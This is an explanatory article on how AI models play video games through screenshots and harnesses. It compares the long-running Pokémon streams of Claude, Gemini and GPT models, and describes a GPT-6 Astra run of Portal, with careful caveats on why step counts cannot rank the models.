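# AI models that operate computers through the screen: game playthroughs, what they show, and what they cost

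## How a model plays or works through a screen

A general AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, can operate a computer program much as a person does, by looking at the screen and pressing keys or clicking a mouse. The model itself only receives a screenshot and returns a short piece of text naming an action, such as a click at certain coordinates or a press of the A button. A separate program, called the harness, takes the screenshot, carries out the action and manages the record of earlier play. The same arrangement works for web forms and video games, and since 2025 several general models have finished whole games this way.

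Games are useful for studying these models because they are long and their progress is easy to follow. David Hershey, the Anthropic employee who built the public stream Claude Plays Pokémon, said in Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* that he wanted to see how the model handles work over a very long period. What a finished game shows about the model depends on how much of the work the harness did.

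### Origins

Programs learned to play games from the screen before language models could. In the 2010s researchers trained them by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The program tries inputs, receives a score and gradually comes to favour the inputs that raise it. A program trained on one game was usually little use in another. In June 2016 OpenAI listed a single agent that could solve a wide variety of games among its technical goals. Researchers still use reinforcement learning. The agents in *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learned to complete the first part of the game, always starting from the same point.

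General models could describe a picture and reason about it before they could identify where to click. The programmer Simon Willison noted in October 2024 that earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models could not reliably direct clicks because they could not give the coordinates of a spot on a screenshot. A new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet could give those coordinates. Anthropic's documentation, *Computer use*, dates the first version of the tool to 22 October 2024. OpenAI followed in 2025 with a dedicated model, computer-use-preview. It shut that model down on 23 July 2026, according to *OpenAI Computer Use Integration*, a guide from Browserless, which rents out browsers in the cloud. OpenAI no longer needed a separate model, since *Using GPT-6* lists computer use among the ordinary features of its current general models.

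### The control cycle

Desktop tools and game harnesses follow the same cycle:

1. The harness captures a screenshot.
2. It sends the screenshot to the model, together with the instructions and the history of earlier turns.
3. The model reasons about what the screen shows and what to do next.
4. The model returns one input or a short sequence of inputs.
5. The harness carries out the inputs in the program.
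6. The harness captures the changed screen, and the cycle starts again.

One pass through these steps is a turn. In OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, the cycle ends when the model stops returning actions. The possible actions are clicking, double-clicking, scrolling, typing, waiting, pressing a key, dragging, moving the pointer, and asking for a screenshot.

In a worked example from Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the user asks the model to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. After seeing a screenshot, the model writes that it will open the web browser and returns two calls. The first is a left click at [512, 742], which is 512 pixels from the left edge and 742 from the top, and the second requests a new screenshot. The harness performs the click on a virtual machine, then returns "OK" and the new image. A longer batch might click on a text field, type "pictures of cats"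 and then take a screenshot. If the click fails, the harness must skip the remaining actions, because the text would otherwise go into whatever field was active. The harness then reports which action failed, and the model plans again. Wrong coordinates are a known source of error. Anthropic also advises developers to use the tool where speed is not critical.

A turn in a handheld game is even simpler. Qingze Hu, a Pokémon fan who built a minimal harness for Pokémon FireRed, published every part of one in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased on the Fable 5 launch page* (2026). Each turn, the model, Claude Fable 5, receives the current frame at twice its original size, its own notes, and a fixed question about what it will do next. The model briefly states what it sees and what it intends to do, then calls a button tool. If the character is at the bottom of a corridor,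 for example, the model might call the tool with "up" five times, one of the most common sequences in Hu's log. The harness passes the presses to the game, waits until the picture stops changing so that the model does not get a half-scrolled text box, and captures the next frame.

The model receives no input between frames, so it does not see the character walk or hear the bump when he hits a wall, as Engadget pointed out about Claude's play. It can tell that a path is blocked only from a new frame that looks like the old one.

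Providers bill for each turn by the token, a small unit of text or image data, and publish list prices for input and output tokens. Each request includes the history, so a long run resends much of the same material, and providers charge a reduced rate for this cached input.

### What an emulator adds

Most of the Pokémon runs use an emulator, a program that imitates a handheld console on an ordinary computer. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, describes such a set-up in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), the information page of his public stream. His harness connects to an emulator called mGBA, which accepts button presses and supplies screenshots and data such as the player's position and the state of the team.

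Unlike a console, an emulator also lets the developer freeze the game while the model reasons, or save the complete state of the imitated machine to a file and restore it later. The developer can then start every run at the same point or replay a lost battle. Hu left out such retries, arguing that they replace the model's skill with the engineer's.

Access to the game's memory matters most. A running game stores its state at numbered addresses, and a harness programmed with those addresses can read it. In Pokémon Red, the value at address 0xD057 shows whether a battle has begun. *PokéAI* (Liu, Sui and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that relies on this kind of information in text form and has three agents, one to plan, one to act and one to check the result. A PC game such as Portal runs without an emulator, so the harness developer has to find other ways to pause it or read its state.

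### Levels of help

Once a harness can read the game's memory, its developer has to choose how much of that information to pass to the model. The table is ordered roughly from the least help to the most, and many harnesses combine several rows.

| What the harness supplies | Weakness it makes up for |
|---|---|
| Screenshots and the model's own notes (screen-only play) | Limited memory |
| A coordinate grid over the screenshot, with walkable tiles and obstacles marked | Poor reading of pixel art |
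| Game-state data as text: place name, position, team, inventory | Misread screens and invented locations |
| A map of the areas explored so far | No lasting memory of places |
| A path-finding tool | Weak spatial reasoning |
| A second model that criticises the first | Loops and persistent false beliefs |

An anonymous developer tried most of these on Pokémon Red in 2025 with Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, and described the results in *Research Notes*. Claude could not tell which tile was which, so it used its navigation tool poorly until the developer drew coordinates on the screenshot. Red squares on obstacles and cyan ones on open ground reduced the attempts to walk through tables, but the models still mistook bare ground for buildings. Without the place name, the models made up a location and acted on it. Even with the name, they argued that the label must be wrong, until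 the developer added a stern warning that it came directly from the game's memory. These are one person's observations, without controlled trials, but they fit Hershey's statement to Engadget that he gave Claude a reading of the game's memory because it misread the screen.

Zhang's harness for Gemini went further by keeping a text map that filled in as the character explored, recording each tile's type and number of visits. Zhang defended the map by saying that people build one in their heads and current models cannot. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) says that Zhang removed all images for part of a run, and the model played about as well as before. With that much text, a run tests planning and memory but reveals little about whether a model can play from the screen.

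"Path-finding" covers two different aids. Claude's navigator is ordinary code that works out the route to a tile the model picks on the screen, then walks it. Zhang's pathfinder is another instance of Gemini, prompted to work out the route by reasoning alone. Julian Bradshaw, who compared the two harnesses in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon* (2025), thought Claude's tool was arguably better but Gemini's labels and maps were a significant advantage, so it is hard to rank the harnesses by how much they help overall. Small fixes also help the model. A list of changes quoted by the forum user Joshua Levine shows that the navigator for Claude Opus 4.5 avoided floor tiles that spin the player around, which the model had no way to notice.

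The critic has a mixed record. In Zhang's set-up, a second instance of Gemini reviewed the play every 25 turns, pointed out errors and suggested what to do next. *Research Notes* reports that such a critic helped on balance, but sometimes repeated a false claim from the main model, which gave the claim more weight. *Gemini 2.5* attributes some of that model's fixations to its critic.

Newer models can supply some of the help themselves. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compares agents that could improve only their memory with agents that could also write their own tools. In one puzzle game, GPT-5.6 Terra with memory alone cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could write small programs to read the pixels, it cleared the same level in 32 actions and the whole game in 256. The model had struggled to read the board, but its strategy was adequate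 once it could. In a second game, Claude Opus 4.8 cleared all eight levels either way, in 271 actions with memory alone and 104 with tools. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026) reports that by Opus 4.7's 2026 run, Hershey had removed the critic and some visual hints from Claude's Pokémon harness and added a zoom tool and a store for old screenshots.

Descriptions of harnesses need checking against the code. Hu examined nine well-known open-source harnesses for Pokémon and found just one that gave the model only screenshots. That harness had no memory mechanism and stopped after 100 turns. Another harness never passed the screenshot to the model.

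### Compaction, notes and false notes

A model can take in only a limited amount of text and images at once. This limit is called its context window, and a game that lasts thousands of turns exceeds it. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts more than a million tokens, but *Gemini 2.5* reports that the model tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans once the history grew well past 100,000 tokens. The report calls this observation anecdotal.

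Harnesses therefore use compaction. Every 20 turns, Hu's harness asks the model to summarize where it is, what has worked and what comes next, then replaces the history, including pictures, with the summary. Zhang's does this every 100 turns, and every 1,000 turns it also compresses the accumulated summaries. Many harnesses also keep notes that the model can rewrite at any time. Hu's harness stores these notes outside the history and sends them to the model every turn, so compaction doesn't change them.

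After compaction, the original screens are gone and the model has only its own account of them, so errors in that account can persist. In an early test of Hu's harness, a small local model wrote in its notes that all movement directions failed. It then relied on that note instead of the live screen for more than 1,800 turns, until Hu abandoned the run. The prompt now instructs the model to treat its notes as past guesses and to retest them when it seems stuck.

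A model can also lose information when it rewrites its notes. Hu's *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness* describes a run in which the Chinese model Kimi K3 delivered a parcel that the story requires and recorded the delivery. Sixteen minutes later it rewrote its notes, dropped that line and listed the errand as unfinished again. It walked back to the first town to repeat the job and lost about 470 turns. Hu then changed the instructions to warn that anything left out of a new version would be lost. In the next run the model rewrote its notes 69 times instead of 160, made each version about three times as long, and marked the parcel as delivered. The comparison is suggestive at best, because there was only one run with each set of instructions and the starting Pokémon differed. In the second run the model also recorded a false rule about roadside trees, marked it as hard-won knowledge,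 and did not correct it after seeing later screenshots.

Some false beliefs come from training. While playing Pokémon Blue, Gemini spent many hours looking for Tea, a drink that a guard demands in the game's remakes but that does not exist in Blue. *Gemini 2.5* calls it "context poisoning" when such an error spreads through the model's goals and summaries, so that correcting it in one place leaves it in others. Models can also lose accurate notes. Engadget reported that Claude once deleted everything it had written about the cave Mt. Moon because it wrongly believed it had already got through.

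### Paused and real-time play, turns and inputs

A model takes seconds to answer, and in many games a delay that long is enough to decide the outcome. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 6.1 seconds per call for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at low reasoning effort. If the game pauses during each call, the delay has no effect inside the game. If the game keeps running, each input responds to a screen that is several seconds old, and the model can act only as often as it answers. With a harness named VISTA, which sends at most one action per call, the model succeeded in 84.1% of attempts on a set of browser games when they paused for each call, and in 42.9% when they ran in real time.

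How much a slow model loses by playing in real time depends on the game. Zhao and colleagues separate games where doing nothing hurts the player, such as shooters, from games that simply continue and games that wait for input. Pokémon mostly waits, so a slow model loses little. For faster games, their harness reduces the delay by letting the model write a short program that monitors the screen and presses keys on its own for up to two minutes, at about 0.4 seconds per step. The harness maintained an 80.0% success rate on the same browser games in real time.

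Developers' labels are not always reliable here either. Hu states that FireRed ran in real time and never paused, but the in-game clock advanced only about 19 minutes in a session of 6 hours and 45 minutes, which suggests that the game stood still for most of the session.

The program-writing harness is another reason to count turns and inputs separately. Zhao and colleagues allow each attempt 100 model calls and 2,000 environment steps, where a step is one input or a deliberate wait. A harness that sends one action per call could use at most 100 of those steps. Hu's run fell between the two, with Claude Fable 5 sending an average of 3.3 key presses per turn. Opus 4.8 never sent more than three per turn in informal runs on the same harness. OpenAI's 2025 preview tool returned one action per call, and its successor returns a batch.

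Sources use "step", "action" and "tool call" for both model turns and individual button presses, so a falling count does not always mean more efficient play. A commenter on *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* made this point about Opus 4.7, whose harness accepted longer button sequences than before. The run took fewer steps than earlier ones, but the commenter suspected that Opus 4.7 needed more button presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress. *Gemini 2.5* avoids this problem by reporting progress in hours, but that measure depends on how quickly each model answers.

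## Public runs of Pokémon Red and Blue, 2025 to 2026

Most of the public evidence about AI models playing long games comes from three channels on the streaming site Twitch: Claude Plays Pokémon, Gemini Plays Pokémon and GPT Plays Pokémon. Each channel broadcast a model playing one game almost continuously for weeks or months. The developers changed the harnesses and switched to newer models as companies released them, so the streams are observations of changing systems, not experiments. Viewers kept many of the records, and the records have gaps. On Manifold's *What will happen during the fourth run of Claude Plays Pokemon?* (2025), a page where people bet play money on Claude's progress, the organizer had to settle some bets by deduction because the stream went down for several days while Claude kept playing.

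Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue are nearly identical games. The player wins eight badges by defeating gym leaders, crosses a cave called Victory Road, and then has to beat four expert trainers called the Elite Four, followed by a Champion. Obstacles along the way require special moves. Cut removes small trees, Surf crosses water and Strength pushes boulders. The models handled individual battles fairly well but lost most of their time in caves, mazes and large buildings.

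### Claude before Opus 4.5

Hershey began the Claude project on the side in June 2024, around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Information reported that an older version, 3.0 Sonnet, could not get the game going. Hershey told Engadget that early on, it was a big deal when Claude left the hero's house and found Professor Oak, the character who hands out the first Pokémon.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was the first Claude model to get far enough in the game to be worth showing. In the run that Anthropic publicized with the model, it won three badges in about 35,000 actions. In a later, slower public run, it left Mt. Moon, the first large cave, at step 21,496 and won its third badge at around step 61,000, according to the notes on Manifold. When Bradshaw compared the streams in April 2025, that run had reached about 215,000 actions without a fourth badge. Its last notable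 gain, the move Flash, had come at about 118,000 actions, some 500 hours earlier. The gap between the two runs in reaching three badges is an early sign of how much one model's results can vary.

Claude often got stuck because of a mistaken assumption, and could stay stuck long after a person would have tried something else. In one early run, it searched for a nonexistent path around Mt. Moon. Whenever it wandered into the cave and got close to the real exit, it deliberately let its whole team faint so that it would return to a point outside the cave and could resume the search.

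Hershey relaunched the stream with Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, live on stage at an Anthropic developer event. The game ran on a machine in his basement, he explained in the recorded talk, *Claude plays Pokemon*. At about step 38,000, Opus 4 entered Rock Tunnel, a dark cave that no earlier run had reached, and it was in Lavender Town by step 52,279. It then went on to Celadon City, where it could not get past the gym of Erika, the fourth gym leader, or the Team Rocket Hideout, a maze beneath the city.

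In *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* (2025), Bradshaw and a friend who had watched much of the stream wrote that Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 had made no real progress beyond Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is fair if progress means badges, but the Manifold notes show that Opus 4 explored new ground, and Bradshaw and his friend accept that the later models reached their sticking points sooner.

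### Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6

Opus 4.5 took over in November 2025 and finally got past both obstacles in Celadon City. It recognized doors, shops and gyms as soon as they appeared, and used its notes much more consistently than earlier models had. It still spent about four days, or 8,000 steps, circling Erika's gym looking for a way in. It tried to use Cut, the right move, on the roof, although the tree it had to remove was in plain view. Eventually it left for the hideout without getting in. When it returned more than 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost immediately.

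Claude used about 9,000 of those steps on a single spot in the hideout. The floor there has arrows that slide the player along, and the only way forward was over two arrows to Claude's left. Claude was trying to reach the elevator, which it correctly placed to the right. It visited the spot dozens of times but, by Bradshaw and his friend's count, seemed to detect the arrows fewer than five times. At one point it mistook a grey wall for the elevator. The two argue that Claude's vision was worst near a goal, when it had a strong expectation of what it would find.

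The next obstacle was Silph Co., an office tower where the player needs a Card Key that lies on the ground in an out-of-the-way spot. Opus 4.5 treated items on the ground as worthless and often missed them, even though the harness put a small text label on each one. It rarely saw the key, and when it did, it usually mistook it for an irrelevant character. It took just over 50,000 steps in the building, compared with 29,000 for the whole game up to that point, before it picked up the key on one trip for no obvious reason. These figures come from *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, the later post in which Bradshaw and the same friend followed the stream to its end.

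The Safari Zone, which viewers had expected to be a serious barrier, took Claude Opus 4.5 only 8,000 steps. It missed an item there that it later had to trade for Strength, the move that pushes boulders, but it had written down the item's location and went straight back when it needed the move. In the Cinnabar Mansion, where switches open some barriers and close others, it could not work out which switch affected which barrier. It kept recording wrong conclusions and relying on them, and it took 112,000 steps to find the key it needed.

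The Mansion probably took less time than the "multi-month saga" described in the post. Opus 4.5 averaged about 22 seconds per step over roughly its first 300 hours, and at that pace 112,000 steps take about four weeks. The run stalled in Victory Road at about 230,000 steps, and Hershey reset it for Opus 4.6 soon afterwards.

Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, less than a sixth of the 199,000 that Opus 4.5 took for the stages listed above. Most of the difference comes from Silph Co. and the Mansion, where Opus 4.5 spent 162,000 steps. It spent about 37,000 on everything else, not far above Opus 4.6's total. Opus 4.6 also had to get through both buildings, so not getting trapped in them is an achievement, but with one run per model it is hard to say how much was luck. Opus 4.6 then got stuck in Victory Road for months.

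### Opus 4.7 finishes the game

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 with sharper vision, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). In May it became the first Claude model to finish Pokémon Red. Hershey had given it the zoom tool and screenshot store described earlier and relaxed the limits on button presses. For example, Claude could press A several times in one turn during dialogues and menus, which let it run away from the frequent random battles in caves in fewer turns.

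Opus 4.7 played better in several small ways. It could avoid trainers, who start a fight when the player walks into their line of sight. It was also quicker to abandon an approach that wasn't working. In Silph Co. it mistook a door for a conveyor belt and could not use the Card Key. It left, did something else and solved the problem on a later visit. After losing a close battle against the Champion, it bought healing items before trying again.

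Claude's readiness to move on also wasted time. A commenter on the post described it moving back and forth between dungeons that it could have finished one at a time. When it had trouble in Rock Tunnel, it went to get Flash, a move that lights up the cave for human players. Claude didn't need Flash because the harness already marked the walkable tiles in the dark.

The number of steps in the winning run is uncertain because Hershey has not published a log. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster's review of earlier predictions, gives about 112,000 steps over multiple months. Both details match the account of Opus 4.5 in the Cinnabar Mansion, so the forecaster may have confused the two runs. The winning run began after 16 April and ended in May, so it lasted at most about six weeks. That was enough time for 112,000 steps at one every 35 seconds, but the total seems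 high. Opus 4.6 had needed only 30,000 steps to reach Victory Road, and the commenter said that longer button sequences saved Opus 4.7 a huge number of steps.

### The Victory Road switches

To cross Victory Road, the player has to push boulders onto floor switches, which open barriers elsewhere in the cave. Each switch is a single tile with a round mark on it. Bradshaw and his friend think Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed because they could not see the switches. Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach. This became impractical as the puzzles grew, and the model became less certain that there was a switch at all. Opus 4.7 could see the switches, even without the zoom tool, and finished the game.

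Another viewer disputed this in a reply to the post. In this viewer's account, Opus 4.6 did see that one tile looked different and considered several explanations, including that it might be a switch. Usually it decided that the tile was an item or floor decoration and moved on. It once wrote a note describing what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles until the model deleted it while tidying its memory files. It sometimes had the idea of finding the right tile before moving any boulders, but then got distracted by a ladder or went back to walking into walls. The viewer concluded that the main problem was strategy, with visual memory contributing.

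According to the viewer, Opus 4.6 repeatedly mentioned an unusual tile in its reasoning, so the claim that it could not see the switches is too strong. The deleted note describing what a switch looked like is the most useful evidence, because the model and its vision were the same with and without it. Opus 4.6 did better with the note, which suggests that it could pick out the tile once it knew what to look for. A child who had played that far into the game would know what an ordinary item looks like and guess that the odd tile matters, but Opus 4.6 had to work this out again each time its history was compacted.

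At least one long delay came from poor planning rather than poor visual memory. Opus 4.7 had the location of a switch in its notes and pictures of it in its screenshot store, but it still took nearly a day to find the solution, which was to keep pushing the boulder left.

The success of Opus 4.7 cannot settle the dispute, because several things changed at once. The model had better vision, but it could also store screenshots, send longer sequences of inputs and escape random battles in fewer turns. It was also lucky never to have a Pokémon that knew Dig, a move that earlier Claudes often used to leave a cave when they were confused, which reset the puzzles inside. When Opus 4.7 found the item that teaches the move, its team was full of Pokémon that could not learn it, and it later threw the item away. One commenter considered this important, but another thought Dig would only have wasted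 time, since Opus 4.7 had good notes on the solutions and re-solved each puzzle several times anyway.

A fairer test would give Opus 4.6 the new harness, or show it still images of the cave and ask it to point out the switch. Bradshaw and his friend told a reader that they did not know how earlier versions would do with the newer tools. The viewer was also working from memory, and was less sure about Opus 4.5 than about Opus 4.6. The available evidence suggests that Opus 4.6 could see the switches at least some of the time but did not reliably recognize or remember them, and that it rarely searched for them before it started pushing.

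### Gemini's two runs of Pokémon Blue

Zhang started Gemini Plays Pokémon on 28 March 2025 and built the harness during the run, adding tools and editing the prompt as problems came up. For example, Gemini got lost on one floor of the Team Rocket Hideout, where successive Claude models spent months. Zhang told it directly to stay on that floor and solve the maze, but it left anyway. On 14 April he gave it a pathfinder, and with that it solved the maze. For Victory Road he added another instance of the model just for boulder puzzles.

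On his information page, Zhang rejected the charge of cheating. He said that his changes improved Gemini's general reasoning and that he gave only one specific hint, which was that the model had to speak to a certain character twice to get a key because of a bug in the game. His instruction about the maze floor looks like a second hint, although Gemini ignored it. Zhang, whose viewers could watch him make his changes, also pointed out that Hershey had refined Claude's harness in similar ways before going public.

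Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the game on 2 May, after 813 hours according to Google and 816 according to viewers. Bradshaw and his friend counted 106,505 actions. Zhang then froze the harness and started again. He reset an attempt launched on 17 May so that a new run could begin on 22 May alongside the relaunched Claude stream. He promised to intervene in this run only if a limitation of the system left the model completely stuck, in which case he would fix it and start over. Gemini finished this run in 406.5 hours and 36,801 actions.

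The number of actions fell by 65%, but the time fell by only 50%, because each action took longer:

- First run: 813 hours ÷ 106,505 actions = about 27 seconds per action.
- Second run: 406.5 hours ÷ 36,801 actions = about 40 seconds per action.

The first figure may be slightly too high. Bradshaw reported that the stream's timer and action counter were off for roughly the first 48 hours. Zhang later added the missing hours to the timer but could not tell how many actions to add to the counter. If the final count omits those actions, the true pace was closer to 26 seconds per action.

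Heavier use of the helpers could explain the slower pace. *Gemini 2.5* reports that the pathfinder often had to reason over more than 100,000 tokens and could return a route of 50 moves, or up to 150 in extreme cases. Planning a long route takes more time than choosing a single step, but can replace many such choices. Zhang had also moved to a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may have spent longer on each answer. The totals are not enough to separate these possible causes.

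The harness may not account for the whole improvement, because the second run also used a different version of Gemini. In that run, Gemini had a complete set of tools from the start and a prompt telling it to act like someone new to the game. Google thought this prompt had reduced false beliefs. Gemini also took a longer route, through an optional dungeon called the Seafoam Islands, so the saving on comparable parts of the game was probably larger than the difference between the two totals.

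Gemini still made basic mistakes. It needed seven attempts to beat the Elite Four and the Champion, with a team that was less overpowered than in the first run. After some defeats it spent many hours solving Victory Road again, although it could have flown straight back to the Elite Four. It also tried to restore its team's health with Full Heal, an item that only cures conditions such as poison, even though it described the item's effect correctly when asked directly.

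### Fewer aids for Gemini, and GPT-5's short run

Zhang later repeated the challenge with progressively weaker harnesses. By about March 2026, Gemini had finished Pokémon Blue without the text map, the ready-made pathfinder, the boulder specialist or the data on which tiles were walkable. Bradshaw and his friend considered this harness comparable to Claude's, so Gemini probably beat Claude to the finish on roughly equal terms. They relied on notes from the Twitch stream, the only public record they could quickly find. Gemini could still write its own Python programs to find routes, and they left readers to judge how much that helped.

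The third stream, GPT Plays Pokémon, began in 2025 with OpenAI's o3 running on the Gemini harness, according to a user on Manifold. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reports that o3 finished Pokémon Red in 18,184 steps and GPT-5 in 6,470. The article treats these as steps walked by the game's hero, but in discussions of these streams, a step normally means one turn by the model, which can move the hero many tiles. Because both runs were on the same stream, the drop of almost two-thirds is easier to interpret than a comparison with Claude, but only to the extent that the harness stayed the same.

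A good map probably accounts for much of the low count. Bradshaw and his friend described how, on the more heavily equipped streams, the model is prompted to explore nearly everything first, so it soon has a text map of the whole area. It can place markers on the map and use a navigator to plan the route. GPT-5.1 had similar aids in what they called a fairly minimal harness, and it finished Pokémon Crystal, a longer game, in 9,454 steps and 108 hours, about three times as long as a human player takes. They took this as a reminder that a more intelligent model is not the only way to improve play, and was not necessarily the most effective one at the time.

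### Why the counts cannot rank the models

| Model | Game | Result | Reported count | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, public run | Red | Three badges | About 215,000 by April 2025 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Red | Stuck in Victory Road | About 230,000 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Red | Stuck in Victory Road | About 30,000 to get there | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | Finished | Unknown | At most about six weeks |
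| Gemini 2.5 Pro, harness under development | Blue | Finished | 106,505 | 813 hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, harness fixed | Blue | Finished | 36,801 | 406.5 hours |
| o3 | Red | Finished | 18,184 | |
| GPT-5 | Red | Finished | 6,470 | |

The table shows GPT-5 far ahead of Gemini and both far ahead of Claude, but these gaps may partly reflect differences between the harnesses. In an early comparison from Google, in April 2025, Gemini had got nearly twice as far as Claude with about a third of the actions. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google's AI Studio product, noted when he promoted the result that the harnesses differed. Zhang asked people not to treat his stream as a benchmark. When someone on Reddit asked why Gemini was doing so much better, he credited the "better framework".

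Claude and Gemini had different navigation tools, and experienced viewers disagreed about which harness helped more. Bradshaw thought Claude's navigator was arguably the better route-finding tool, but a commenter on his comparison objected that it could only reach tiles on the current screen. Gemini's pathfinder could plan a route across any area the model had already explored. Claude therefore had to work out its own route around a wall when the way around was off the screen, which was one of the hardest tasks for either model.

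The size of a step also changed within the Claude stream, since a step by Opus 4.7 could contain more button presses than one by 3.7 Sonnet. The game lets players complete many tasks in different orders, and Opus 4.7 often entered one dungeon, left for another and came back. Charts of steps against milestones hide this movement when they show one milestone after another.

Both developers also changed their harnesses between models, and Zhang did so during a run. According to the change list that Levine quoted, Hershey taught the navigator to handle water and the side entrances of gatehouses for Opus 4.5. He also made the harness wait until the character had stopped spinning before it took a screenshot. Bradshaw and his friend thought that the changes to how the harness handled spinning tiles made the Team Rocket Hideout easier, though not trivial, so Hershey deserves some of the credit for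 getting past it. Step counts don't include the hours that he and Zhang spent on such fixes.

Models also learn about these games from their training data. Bradshaw and his friend think the first Gemini run got much further than Claude 3.5 Sonnet simply because Gemini recalled that the way out of Cerulean City is behind a tree on the east side. Later Claude models recalled this too, along with the overall plot, the rough location of some cave exits and where to find important moves. A model that has learned more from walkthroughs can save thousands of steps without being better at exploring.

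Chance can matter as much as any of this. Gemini once failed the Safari Zone because its bag was full and it could not accept an item it needed, and Claude's time in Mt. Moon varied enormously between attempts. Bradshaw estimated that a rigorous comparison would need at least ten full playthroughs per model, which could take a year, and the models would be out of date by then. The three main developers each had free access only to their own company's models, so nobody ran every model on one harness. The PokéAgent Challenge, a competition with fixed rules, addresses the difficulty of comparing models.

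Speed is a poor measure of intelligence in this game. PokeBotBad, a program written specifically for Pokémon Red, finished it in 1 hour and 48 minutes in 2017. Most people watching the AI streams wanted to know whether a model not built for the game could get through it, and a step count is only a rough measure of that.

### Progress with less help

The streams can still be used to follow one family of models over time. If a developer removes aids and newer models still get further, the improvement is unlikely to come from the harness. Hershey took away the critic, the visual hints and much of the general advice in the prompt, and Claude went from three badges to a finished game. Gemini finished again after its map and specialist helpers were removed. Later in 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 finished the remake Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone.

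The argument is stronger for Gemini than for Claude. Hershey both added and removed aids for Claude, and some of the additions helped in Victory Road. Zhang mostly removed aids for Gemini's later runs. Gemini could write programs to replace some of the missing tools, but its ability to do work that Zhang had previously done for it is itself a sign of improvement.

Progress at particular obstacles is more informative than the totals. In its public run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed about 16,000 steps to get from Pewter City, the town before Mt. Moon, to the far side of the cave. Opus 4.5 got through Mt. Moon itself in about 1,000. The first figure includes a gym and a stretch of road, and the navigator had improved by the later run, but these differences seem too small to explain the whole gap. There was also a large gap at Silph Co. and the Cinnabar Mansion, where Opus 4.5 spent 162,000 steps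 and Opus 4.6 fewer than 30,000. Bradshaw and his friend list new tools for Opus 4.7 but none for Opus 4.6, so comparing Opus 4.5 with 4.6 may be the cleanest comparison the Claude stream offers, although each model had only one run.

Newer models could also have learned more about Pokémon in training. One reader asked whether Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on the game after the publicity. Another replied that the company would probably have done it much earlier, and that the improvement looked gradual. Recalled walkthroughs also don't explain the most important gains well. Puzzles and mazes had caused most of Claude's delays, and Bradshaw and his friend found that the models could recall the story and the general layout but little or nothing about how to solve individual puzzles.

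## A single run of Portal from start to finish

In September 2026, a hobbyist known as cozyblaze published a single run in which GPT-6 Astra played Valve's puzzle game Portal through to the credits in just under a day. The model had become OpenAI's flagship at the start of that month, according to InternetUA's *Результат за добу. ШІ-модель GPT-6 Astra від OpenAI пройшла гру Portal* (2026). The run was shorter than the Pokémon streams, which lasted weeks and used harnesses that their developers kept changing. Cozyblaze put the harness code, settings and cleaned logs on GitHub, so other people can check the run or try to repeat it.

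In Portal (2007), the player sees a 3D world through the main character's eyes and carries a gun that opens two linked holes, called portals, on certain surfaces. Anything that enters one portal comes out of the other at the same speed. The player has to work out where to put the portals and how to use the speed of a fall to reach distant platforms (Rocky, *Incredible! A foreign developer had GPT-6 Astra play Portal on its own*, King of Computer Media, Taiwan, 2026).

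Most of Portal is a series of separate test chambers in a fixed order. A model playing it can't wander off to another dungeon, as Claude did in Pokémon, and it rarely needs to remember a place it left hours ago. But it has to judge angles and distances in three dimensions, which Pokémon never requires.

### The set-up

Cozyblaze ran Astra in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and connected it to a control server on the computer running the game. The connection used the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. The server passed Astra's commands to a modified version of SourcePauseTool, an add-on that speedrunners use to pause Valve's games and script exact inputs.

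Each turn began with the game frozen. Astra received a screenshot, the character's coordinates and the direction of view, then wrote a plan stating how far to turn the view, how long to hold each movement key, and when to jump, crouch, pick up an object or fire a portal. To cross a gap, for example, a plan might turn the character toward a wall, fire a portal, turn back and walk forward for a second. SourcePauseTool unfroze the game, carried out the plan at normal speed and froze the game again, and the server sent Astra a new screenshot. According to Rocky, a plan could contain up to 1,000 steps, or about 99 seconds of play.

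The automatic screenshots were only 360 pixels high, a third of the height of an ordinary high-definition picture, but the coordinates made up for some of the lost detail. Astra could tell whether a wall had blocked it without comparing frames, because two sets of coordinates showed exactly how far it had moved. The run was therefore not screen-only, although Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours* leaves the position data out of its list of what the model had. The press reports mention no data on walls, objects or portals, so Astra probably had to find those in the screenshots.

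Cozyblaze told Astra only to complete Portal, gave it no walkthrough or puzzle hints, and never took over the controls. Cozyblaze also switched off web search and the general tools for running commands and browsing, so Astra could not look up a solution during the run. The only other instruction came after the game ended, when cozyblaze told Astra to let the credits play.

The session was probably too long for one context window. OpenAI's documentation page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a window of 1.05 million tokens, and the run used about 8.4 million tokens in addition to its cached input. Much of that must have been new screenshots, reasoning and plans. InfoQ (2026) describes an experimental Codex feature that lets Astra keep notes from one context window to the next, instead of relying only on compaction, and keeps earlier windows searchable. Astra may have used this feature in the Portal run,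 since cozyblaze ran it in Codex.

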